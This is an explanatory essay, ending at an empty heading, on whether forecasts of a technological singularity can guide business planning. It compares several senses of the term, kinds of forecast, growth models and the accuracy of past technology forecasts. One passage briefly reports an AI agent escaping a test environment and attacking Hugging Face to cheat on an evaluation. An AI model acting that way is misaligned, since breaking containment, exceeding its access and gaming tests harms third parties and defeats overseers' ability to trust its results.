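# Whether forecasts of the singularity can guide what businesses do now

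## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a predicted period in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives change faster than people can follow or predict. The name comes from physics, where a singularity is a place, such as the centre of a black hole, at which the known equations stop giving sensible answers. Technology writers borrowed the word for a future they thought present knowledge could not describe, and for decades it was used mostly in science fiction and by a small circle of futurists. In 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies said the singularity had started or was close. Stripe, a payments company, told its investors that it was already operating on that basis.

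Forecasts of the singularity are hard for a business to plan around. A plan that ignores such a forecast may be worthless if the forecast is right, but a plan built around it may be just as bad if the forecast is wrong, or is right about the laboratories and wrong about everyone else. How much weight a forecast deserves depends first on what is being predicted, and forecasters do not all predict the same thing.

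### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, said "We're in the singularity" on the Moonshots podcast in January, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). One of his hosts had just argued that self-improving AI made the future impossible to predict. Musk agreed, and added that he did not know what happens after the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He was using "singularity" to mean a limit on foresight. Within a month he was using the word more loosely. In *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, Ma (2026) reported that he had described a website where AI programs chat with one another as the beginning of the singularity, although he had already said we were in it.

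Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, followed in July, telling another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, discussed the remark alongside Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", which argued that the transformation would come gradually as each new ability of AI became routine. Fortune (2025) had interpreted the essay as forecasting a slow "take-off", the field's term for the moment AI begins to improve itself, and noted that Altman was not yet describing fully automated self-improvement. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, however, reported the July remark as a claim that AI had reached the threshold of improving itself, a much stronger claim than the essay made.

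Quiroz-Gutierrez spotted a weakness in the gentle version. If the singularity can begin while people remain in control and daily life looks normal, every new AI ability can count as a sign that it has arrived, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against that.

In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said "The singularity is here" in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, according to the text he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He was the most explicit of the four about what he meant, which was that AI systems speed up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he said that AI had supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems, that researchers had used it to design viruses from scratch, and that it was increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment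 by itself.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more careful. He closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and told Semafor that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". In a conversation at Stanford that week, which McDowell (2026) published, he placed that era around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year, and said that much work remained. "Foothills" suggests that the singularity itself is still ahead, so Hassabis does not really belong on a list of people who say it has happened.

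All four men lead or helped to found companies that sell AI, and LaPresse (2026) reported that xAI had just closed a $20 billion funding round when Musk made his January remarks. Hassabis complained at Stanford that some of his peers were far too certain, and suspected that the public had noticed motives such as raising money. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, dismissed the declarations as the sort of thing chief executives say, and doubted that anyone knows what the word means. His first point is a reason to discount the speakers' confidence, but his second goes too far, because the word has several meanings, most of them fairly clear, and each implies something that an observer could watch for.

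### Five senses, and what would confirm each

The oldest meaning is the intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that if a machine surpassed the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In today's terms, this is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, each faster than the last.

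To confirm an intelligence explosion, an observer would have to see AI systems producing their own successors with very little human direction, and the interval between generations shrinking. Automation alone would not be enough, because a fully automated laboratory could still slow down if each improvement were harder to find than the one before.

That had not happened by August 2026. People still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), although AI was taking over parts of the loop. In October, Clark claimed only that AI "is contributing to its own development" and that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. That may help them enormously, but the process still depends on people, so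 it is not yet the loop Good described.

Much of the argument over Altman's remark concerned the singularity in Good's sense. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, said he was wrong, and the objection in University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) is that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. This is a serious objection to the claim that an intelligence explosion is under way, but it mostly doesn't apply to the gradual change described in Altman's essay. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, applied a different test to an incident that occurred days before the podcast. An agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped a closed testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Jackson said a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and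 sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had assigned and OpenAI could still shut them down. His test concerns independence from human control, and Good's loop could in principle run without that independence.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word in a 1993 essay. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to drive progress, and in the line Clark quoted to the IMF he wrote that "our models must be discarded" at that point, because a different reality has taken over. The cause resembles Good's, but Vinge emphasizes the consequence that people can no longer rely on what they know about how the world works to predict what comes next.

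Evidence that prediction is breaking down would have to come from forecasters. Those with good records would begin to fail across many subjects and at shorter and shorter range, and would keep failing after they had taken the new facts into account. One large surprise would not be enough, because wars and pandemics also break models, and people repair them afterwards.

Musk's January interview shows how hard it is to stick to Vinge's sense of the word. Musk advised listeners not to save for retirement, because in ten or twenty years it would not matter. Later he agreed that nobody can see past the event horizon, but then said that humanoid robots would outdo the best human surgeons in three or four years. Nobody can fully accept that the horizon hides what lies beyond it and also make confident predictions about what is there.

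Clark quoted Vinge but described a milder condition, in which people cannot keep up with change but may still be able to predict it. This may already be true in some fields. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Welcome to the singularity* that mathematicians would need months, perhaps years, to understand the proofs. Mathematicians who cannot read that fast can still safely predict that more papers are coming. The difference matters greatly to businesses because firms can plan for having more results than they have time to absorb, but they cannot plan in any detail for a world where their models are useless.

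Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, took up the word in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His argument rests on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so information technology improves exponentially. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with computers around 2045. Kahn describes the merger as an escape from the limits of biological bodies and brains through nanotechnology and brain-computer links.

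Confirming a singularity in Kurzweil's sense would therefore require observing both that computing and related technologies kept multiplying in power for decades and that people took machine intelligence into their own bodies as a normal part of life. The first could happen without the second. None of the four declarations of 2026 depended on people merging with machines, though Kahn notes that both Musk and Altman have talked of it as eventually necessary. LaPresse reported that Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, was planning high-volume production in 2026 and a first human trial of a device to restore sight. These are medical uses for particular patients, very far from the merger Kurzweil had in mind.

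In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), the writer Calum Chace applied the idea to employment. He used the title phrase for the point at which most people become unemployable because machines can do anything they might do for money, and do it better or more cheaply. Official statistics would show the share of working-age people with paid work falling below half and staying there in good years and bad, with no new kinds of job drawing people back as they did after earlier waves of automation.

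Musk came near this claim in January when he said that existing AI could do at least half of white-collar jobs. But he conceded that inertia keeps people doing the same work for quite some time, and what a machine could do is poor evidence about who has a job. Hassabis told the Stanford students nearly the opposite. He thought that for at least the next ten years, people who mastered the tools would become far more capable and productive, though the nature of jobs might change. So two men who both speak of the singularity can disagree about whether a firm should expect to need fewer people or to get more out of each.

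The last sense, which has no founding text, is a sharp upward bend in business trends. It is the closest to Stripe's reasons for thinking that something had changed. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census data that found a 20% jump in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. To count as more than a good year, a bend would have to appear in several unconnected measures, last long enough to rule out a fad or a credit boom, and be caused by AI. This sense is the least dramatic and the easiest to satisfy, because new firms can multiply without any machine being more intelligent than a person.

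Any of these five senses can come true without the others. Axios argued that an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and employees have to decide when to trust the new systems. Good's loop could close years before a manufacturer saw any change in its orders, and the manufacturer's market could also speed up while the loop stayed open. From here on, "the singularity" without qualification means the broad idea of AI-driven change that outruns people's ability to follow or predict it, and the narrower senses go by their authors' names.

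### Why the dates now matter to a budget

Near-term strategy means the choices a firm makes now that commit money, people or reputation over roughly the next one to three years. A firm's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers the consequences when making a decision.

In December 2026, the board of a company that makes glass bottles might approve a budget for 2027 to 2029, covering staff, advertising and software. At the same meeting, it might decide whether to build a plant that has to run for fifteen years to repay its cost. Both decisions are part of near-term strategy because they commit money straight away, but their planning horizons are very different. The company can drop the software at the next renewal if it disappoints, but it will still own the plant if demand for bottles collapses in year six.

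When Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, a board setting a three-year budget or approving a plant with a fifteen-year payback had no reason to consider his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, even if it was exactly right. The budget would have ended two decades before that date, and the plant would have repaid its cost by about 2020. Kurzweil has not changed his date, but a budget for 2027 to 2029 now reaches it.

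Other forecasters have given dates that are as soon or sooner. At Davos in January, Musk said in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by the end of 2027 at the latest. OpenAI's chief scientist has set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis's date for AGI falls just after the budget period ends, or just before if AGI comes early, which he said was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

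A near date does not make a forecast accurate. In 2024 Musk predicted that AGI would arrive by 2025, and when it did not, he moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). Forecasts also give dates for different events: a machine smarter than any person, an automated researcher, or a general intelligence. A bottle maker's board would need to know when its customers, costs or competitors will change, and none of these forecasts gives that date.

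## Whether a singularity forecast is a prediction, a scenario or an assumption

When someone tells the bottle maker's board that AI will transform manufacturing by 2029, the board first needs to know what kind of statement this is. The speaker may be giving carefully considered odds, reading a date off a chart, telling a story to stretch the imagination, or explaining how his own company has chosen to act. Most statements about the singularity are one of five kinds.

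| Kind | What it is | What a planner may infer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A statement that something will happen, with a date or a probability | How likely the event is by that date, if the forecaster is any good | The date passes without the event; for probabilities, a poor record over many forecasts |
| Trend extrapolation | A past series of measurements, continued forward by a rule | Where the quantity will be if the causes of the trend persist | The measurements leave the curve |
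| Conditional forecast | A statement that if one thing happens, another will follow | What to expect if the condition comes true, and nothing about whether it will | The condition comes true and the result does not follow |
| Scenario | A consistent account of one possible future, offered without the claim that it will happen | Which plans would go badly in that future | A contradiction in the story, or a step that cannot happen |
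| Planning assumption | Something an organisation decides to treat as true when it acts, whatever its probability | How that organisation will behave | Nothing, though it can prove expensive |

### Sorting the statements

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) contains a real prediction. Vernor Vinge mentioned a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making the same claims for thirty years, so he gave dates: he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He still held to 2030 when the consultancy Roland Berger interviewed him in 2018, but he began with the words "If such a development is possible". If 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, that condition makes the miss harder to interpret, because Vinge may have had the date wrong or such intelligence may be impossible.

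In a passage that Vinge quotes, I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but one miss cannot refute a forecast of slightly better than even odds. It takes many forecasts to show whether the events a person calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a more detailed prediction in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They defined this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. This definition is much clearer than "the singularity", but it is still a poor resolution criterion (an observation agreed in advance that will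 settle whether a forecast was right). No company is likely to face that choice, so judges would have to guess what it would prefer.

The forecast also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it is partly conditional. If governments capped AI research in 2027, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong. Such a cap is a realistic possibility, because Sam Altman called for limits of that kind on a podcast in December, as *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports.

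On the same podcast, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In July, less than five months earlier, he had said we were in it. Taken literally, the remarks conflict, but nobody can say which was mistaken because, as Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. Neither remark includes a date or a probability. A planner can infer little from them except that Altman expects very large changes soon.

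Trend extrapolations usually come with dates, so they are easy to mistake for predictions, but they assume that whatever produced the trend will go on producing it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* tried to date the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their preferred method starts with how much AI already speeds up programmers. They estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the doubling until the gain is large enough to count as an automated coder. The forecast may be wrong because the doubling stops, or because they chose the wrong threshold for an automated coder.

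Good's intelligence explosion is a conditional forecast, because it starts only if someone builds a machine that is better than people at designing machines. A reader can accept his argument and still doubt that such a machine will exist this century. The forecast would be proved wrong only if someone built the machine and no explosion followed.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress through 2027. When Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced it, they called it a "concrete scenario", said they were highly uncertain, and hoped it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare. They also included many specific numbers and later graded their accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised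 to about 75%. They calculated that if progress continued at 65%, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario sets in 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

A planner can see from the grading how closely the early chapters matched events, which most scenarios don't offer. The grading does not show how likely the ending is, because many different stories could share the same first year. Like scenario planners, a board can use *AI 2027* to look for plans that would fail in the world it describes, without believing that it will happen.

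Stripe's statement about the singularity is a planning assumption. In its letter to investors, Stripe (2026) wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", which describes a choice about how to act, since people can't decide facts. The press coverage makes this easy to miss, because Kahn quoted the company as announcing that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", which sounds like a claim of fact. Stripe added in the letter that nobody can know specifically how AI will reshape the world, and that many wise people's predictions have already proved false.

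*The Silicon God Delusion*, a commentary on the letter, criticized Stripe for discussing the singularity only in terms of company formation, and asked whether it was a global event or one limited to North America, Stripe's main market. Both points are fair, but they concern Stripe's reason for the assumption, which was a large upward bend in long-run trends such as the creation of new firms. Anyone with the figures can check whether that bend exists. If it disappeared next year, Stripe would lose its reason and might have wasted money, but its decision to act as if the singularity had begun could not prove false as a prediction can.

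People make mistakes when a statement changes kind as it passes from one person to another. A consultant presents *AI 2027* to the bottle maker as a story, a director remembers it as a forecast, and by the next budget it has become an assumption that nobody chose. Similarly, Stripe's letter is evidence of what Stripe saw in its own figures and how it intends to behave, but the directors might take it as expert testimony that the singularity has begun. A bottle maker may have good reasons to behave differently from Stripe.

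### Why the date depends on one exponent

Some forecasts look more solid because a date comes out of an equation. Let x be the size of something that helps to produce more of itself, such as the stock of knowledge or the output of an economy, and suppose that it grows like this:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

The left side is the speed at which x grows, k is a constant, and e measures how strongly the growth rate depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, k·x^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises as x gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

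Doublings that keep getting shorter can add up to a finite time. With e = 1, each takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 16.7 years, the next ones take 8.3 years, 4.2 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 33 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, obtains the general result by adding up the time needed for each small gain, all the way from the present level to infinity. For the equation above, the sum is

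t* = 1/(e·g)

where t* is the time left until x becomes infinite and g is the growth rate today. With g at 3% a year, roughly the pace of the world economy, the formula gives these results:

| e | First doubling | Growth rate ten years from now | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 years | 4.3% | 33 years |
| 0.5 | 19.5 years | 3.5% | 67 years |
| 0.1 | 22.3 years | 3.1% | 333 years |
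| 0 | 23.1 years | 3.0% | never |

An economy with e = 0.1 would eventually reach infinity, unlike one with e = 0, but ten years from now their growth rates would differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Past data don't help much either. With e = 0.1, growth twenty years ago would have been 2.8% instead of 3%, and a single recession changes growth by more than that. An economist who estimated e at 0.1, give or take 0.1, could conclude only that the economy would reach infinity in 167 years at the earliest, and possibly never.

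Measures of AI grow much faster than economies, so they give earlier singularity dates, but not more certain ones. If a quantity's growth rate is proportional to the quantity raised to the power e, and growth starts at a pace that would double it in a year, the quantity reaches infinity in about seventeen months when e = 1 and in more than fourteen years when e = 0.1. Those dates are about thirteen years apart, a gap that covers several of a firm's budgets.

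Researchers have fitted very different curves to the same history. The economist Michael Kremer found that the population growth rate over the past million years had been roughly proportional to population, which corresponds to e = 1 and implies an infinity. The economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three exponential eras, hunting, farming and industry, whose doubling times were 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. Growth is steady within each era, so there is no infinity, though a new and faster era could begin. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reviews Hanson's model and two analyses of a list of evolutionary turning points. Theodore Modis fitted the points with an S-curve that puts us about halfway up, while Ray Kurzweil replotted them and concluded that the rate of such shifts was doubling every decade.

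One such date has just passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues found that a curve with e very close to 1 fitted world population well, and that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was* says the exact day was mostly a joke, but the calculation was real. The curve put growth in 1960 at about 1.5% a year, which meant it would reach infinity in 1/(1 × 0.015), or about 67, years. *Singularity as Phase Transition* (2011) explains that world population left the curve after 1970, mainly because birth rates fell. The equation also left out a biological limit, since even in perfect conditions a population can grow only so much in each generation. The curve's close fit to past data did not show whether the causes of that growth would continue.

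Even a forecaster who knew the growth rate and the general form of the feedback could get very different dates depending on how much AI spending they assumed. In the 1980s Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, modelled a community of human and machine researchers who speed up computing, which makes more machine researchers affordable. Sandberg reports that if spending on AI is high, Solomonoff's equations go to infinity less than five years after machines reach near-human ability. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth, more than twenty-one.

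A small change in the form of the equation can remove the infinity. Ord shows that if x grows at the rate x·log(x), it outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's own model is of this kind, so his date of 2045 is not the moment when a quantity becomes infinite. But his model assumes that computing resources grow at their own steady pace, and Sandberg points out that if knowledge sped up that growth even a little, the same equations would produce an infinity in finite time.

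Nobody needs to worry about growth becoming literally infinite. Sandberg notes that the space people could reach grows at most with the cube of time, because nothing travels faster than light, and that a one-kilogram system a metre across can hold only about 10^43 bits. Ord adds a limit that would apply much sooner. AI systems improve in steps, because someone or something has to design, train and test each new system or manufacture a better chip. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many improvements fit into any finite period, so growth cannot become infinite however large each improvement is. It could still be far faster than any growth in history.

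Sandberg compares the infinities in these models to those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. The equation is best read as a conditional forecast. If growth keeps feeding on itself in this way, something the equation leaves out must change that growth before t*. It might be a shortage of electricity, a law, or a physical limit. A planner cannot work out from the equation which it will be, or whether the change will come one year before t* or thirty.

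The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a good deal for reasons like these. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters ought to revise their dates when they learn something, and this group does so openly. But a bottle maker who had committed to a fifteen-year plant based on any one of those dates would have had to reconsider within months. In August the group wrote that people disagree strongly about how far the trend in AI's coding ability bends upward, which can lead to "vastly different predictions".

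### Vinge's horizon

Suppose a forecaster did get the date right. Vinge's essay contains an argument that the date would still be no help in planning for anything after it. He did not set it out formally, but it has four steps:

1. Every plan relies on a model of how the world works, including how customers, rivals and prices will respond.
2. All our models come from a world in which people are the most intelligent actors.
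3. Once more intelligent entities drive progress, people cannot work out what those entities will do or invent.
4. So the models fail past that point, and no plan can rest on what lies beyond it.

Vinge supported the third step by comparing us with animals, which can adapt to the human world but cannot foresee it. He also wrote that science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future".

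The third step is too strong. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict very confidently who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Superhuman machines would still need energy, and they could not send goods faster than light. Vinge went on to describe life after the singularity in some detail, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. He could have been wrong about all of this, but he evidently thought it was possible to reason about the subject. He also distinguished machines that think like people, only faster, from machines that think in ways we cannot follow, and the horizon argument is much weaker for the first kind.

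A weaker version of the argument still holds. If superhuman machines drive the economy, forecasts that depend on what those machines invent, or on what people will want once they have the inventions, are unreliable. Much of what a business needs to know depends on such forecasts, including whether its product will have buyers.

Despite his pessimism, Vinge wrote that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and that even the largest avalanche begins with something small. He conceded that it may be unclear which small action is the right one. In the Roland Berger interview, he said a "hard takeoff" might last months or even hours, too fast for human planning, whereas a "soft takeoff" could last years or decades and give planners time to guess "which way to jump".

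This reply is partly right. Our models still apply before the horizon, and a slow approach would give a business time to watch, learn and adjust. Altman relied on a similar idea in December, when he said he wanted governments to limit how far AI may outrun people so that we can still "make good predictions about the future". That treats the horizon as something policy can push back.

The part about starting conditions conflicts with the argument it is meant to answer. To say that one starting condition will lead to a better outcome than another, a planner needs a model that links starting conditions to outcomes beyond the horizon. If every model fails there, nobody has grounds for preferring any starting condition. The reply works only if some models still hold there, for example one in which machines built to obey people are less likely to harm them. Vinge has to give up either the claim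 that every model fails or the advice, and it is much more reasonable to give up the claim.

Businesses tend to misapply the argument by counting the years beyond the horizon as worth nothing. That is itself a forecast about those years, as was Musk's advice not to save for retirement. Suppose the bottle maker's board believes the horizon will arrive in year six of its plant's fifteen-year life. If the board really cannot see past that year, it has no more reason to enter zero revenue for the last nine years than to keep the old figure. It can judge the first six years with ordinary models, and it should treat its numbers for the other nine as guesses.

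### Popper and the prediction of knowledge

Vinge thought that foresight would fail when machines overtook us, but the philosopher of science Karl Popper thought that much of the future had always been unpredictable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that scientific laws allow us to predict the course of history, which he called historicism. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had earlier considered historicism merely a poor method, but by 1957 he believed he could refute it.

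*Popper and the Course of History*, by David Gordon in Mises Wire, sets out Popper's argument that we cannot predict the future course of history, because the growth of human knowledge influences history and we cannot predict that growth by rational methods. Popper argues that if we could predict what people will discover, we would already know it, and it would no longer be a future discovery.

Popper's argument applies especially strongly to the singularity, which is supposed to consist largely of new knowledge arriving very fast. But he held that it rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. He accepted conditional forecasts, or predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, and thought economists could use them to test their theories.

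Gordon objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then we do not know it now, but that does not prove there will be any. He compares it to a professor who tells a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers they do not know. His logic is right, so Popper does not have the strict proof he claimed. This makes little difference to a planner, because Gordon himself would bet that things we do not know now will influence history, and a board deciding what to build can rely on a very safe bet as it would on a proof.

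Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* recounts the objection that astronomy and climatology show some long-run prediction to be possible. Astronomy is a poor counterexample, because nothing people learn will alter the date of the next eclipse. Climate is a better one, since inventions change how much carbon people emit. But climate scientists calculate the warming that would follow from different levels of emissions, and these are conditional forecasts of the kind that Popper allowed.

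The objection to Popper's critique that matters most for the singularity is that people may be able to predict how fast knowledge will grow without predicting what it will contain. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the review of growth models, gave a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society on which forms of prediction are possible. In the abstract of that talk, *Popper vs macrohistory*, Sandberg (2021) promised to show where the critique "overshoots its goal". It does seem to overshoot here. When Vinge was writing in 1993, nobody could have described the chips of 2013 in working detail, because doing so would have meant inventing them. But Vinge could see that computer hardware had improved steadily, and anyone who expected it to go on improving rapidly was right. Such progress comes from many separate discoveries, so the total can be steady even when each discovery is a surprise.

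Clark made a forecast of this type in his IMF lecture. He quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, then told the audience to expect science as a whole to speed up. Vinge's strict argument would rule out this forecast, but forecasting the pace of science does not require knowing what anyone will discover.

Clark's forecast of pace is riskier than a forecast about computer chips because it predicts that a long trend will reverse. By his own account, research productivity has been falling in most countries for half a century, while the number of researchers has grown rapidly. Extending that trend cannot produce his forecast, so it has to rest on a theory of what AI can do. A forecast of pace also depends heavily on what the forecaster counts. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that first-rate findings grow only with the logarithm of the effort invested. Under this law, exponentially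 growing effort yields only a steady flow of first-rate findings, even while second-rate findings multiply.

Popper also argued that history has happened only once, and one case is not enough to establish a law. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he wrote that watching a single caterpillar grow, however carefully, will not help anyone predict its transformation into a butterfly. Farnam Street asks whether a supposed law of increasing technological complexity could be tested at all, and the same question applies to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. Rozov suggests one answer in *An Apologia for Theoretical History*, which is to look for several local regularities instead of a single universal law. This is sensible advice for businesses too, because the falling cost of computing has a long record of its own, and a firm can use that record without accepting a law that covers all of evolution.

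Predicting a date is harder than predicting a pace, because a date also depends on how far there is to go. The AI Futures Project had this problem with its main measure, the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. The trend was clear enough to extend, but in August Lifland and colleagues said that nobody knew what length would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would, and called this a huge weakness. Settling that would require knowing what the missing abilities are and what it takes to produce them, and Popper said we cannot have such knowledge in advance.

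The same gap separates forecasts of AI progress from most business questions. The bottle maker can reasonably guess how quickly its software will improve. But even with a perfect forecast of the pace of materials science, it could not know whether someone will invent packaging cheaper than glass, a discovery that could close its plant.

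## How long-range technology forecasts have fared

The bottle maker's board would be sensible to ask how well long-range forecasts have done before it relies on one for its fifteen-year plant. There is less evidence than one might expect. These forecasts look ten or more years ahead, so a researcher who sets up a proper experiment has to wait at least that long for the result.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts that had already come due, so that he didn't have to wait for new ones. He worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants and wanted to know how far to trust them. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from the historical record.

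### Why the record teaches so little

Much of the difficulty in judging these forecasts comes from vague wording. In 1964 forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use sometime between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, early computer networks may have qualified, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Muehlhauser found many forecasts like this, which nobody can judge without first deciding what the forecaster meant.

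Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose forecasts came true half the time did poorly if she was 90% sure of each one, but well if she was 50% sure.

A high score may not show skill, because anyone can score well by forecasting only easy things. To measure skill, a researcher needs a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple continuation of the existing trend. Muehlhauser rarely found one. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most famous forecasting exercises had ever checked how the forecasts turned out, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

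These are reasons to think we don't know how well long-range technology forecasts have fared, and they count equally against anyone who cites a list of famous hits or a list of famous blunders.

Muehlhauser thought the methods of a 2013 study by Shannon Fye and her colleagues were especially transparent. They collected technology forecasts from published documents and checked whether, and when, each event had happened. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those that relied on judgment, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so a planner could not correct their dates by adding a few years. Muehlhauser paid for a follow-up study of long-range forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from too. He was not convinced by how either study estimated the accuracy of random guessing.

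The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in the research for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. Random guessing would get that question right a third of the time, which gave Tetlock a baseline. He asked for forecasts between one and twenty-five years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their target dates when the book appeared, so its "long-term" results mostly concern forecasts of three to five years.

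People often cite the book as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found that accuracy did decline toward chance, but by less than he had assumed. In 2023 Tetlock and his colleagues published results for forecasts of up to twenty-five years that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. They chose the spread of nuclear weapons and national borders as subjects because both change slowly. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on borders, where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range.

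So how far ahead people can forecast depends on what they are forecasting. Tetlock's best long-range results come from subjects that usually stay the same from one year to the next, whereas a singularity would bring rapid change.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

The most useful grading of old technology forecasts covers *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. The book, one of the most respected works of professional futurism, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright graded the list in 2002, and Muehlhauser (2016) analysed the results in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*.

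Albright asked eight experts from various scientific fields to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale. A score of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that had not come true yet, 4 one that was just wrong, and 5 one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

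The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, direct satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and mining with nuclear explosives. The judges disagreed a good deal, especially about vague items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a score much higher than 45%, though 45% might be impressive for such a bold list. They wrote that for each innovation a responsible expert could be found who thought it very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant only that most of the items had a good chance, but rejected that reading because the book has a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or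 take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the more likely list should have had a probability above 83%.

If that is right, the forecasters were extremely overconfident. Muehlhauser compares them with untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. A company that had planned around all 100 innovations would have been wrong about more than half of them, and the forecasters would have given it no warning about which ones.

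### Kurzweil's marks depend on who gives them

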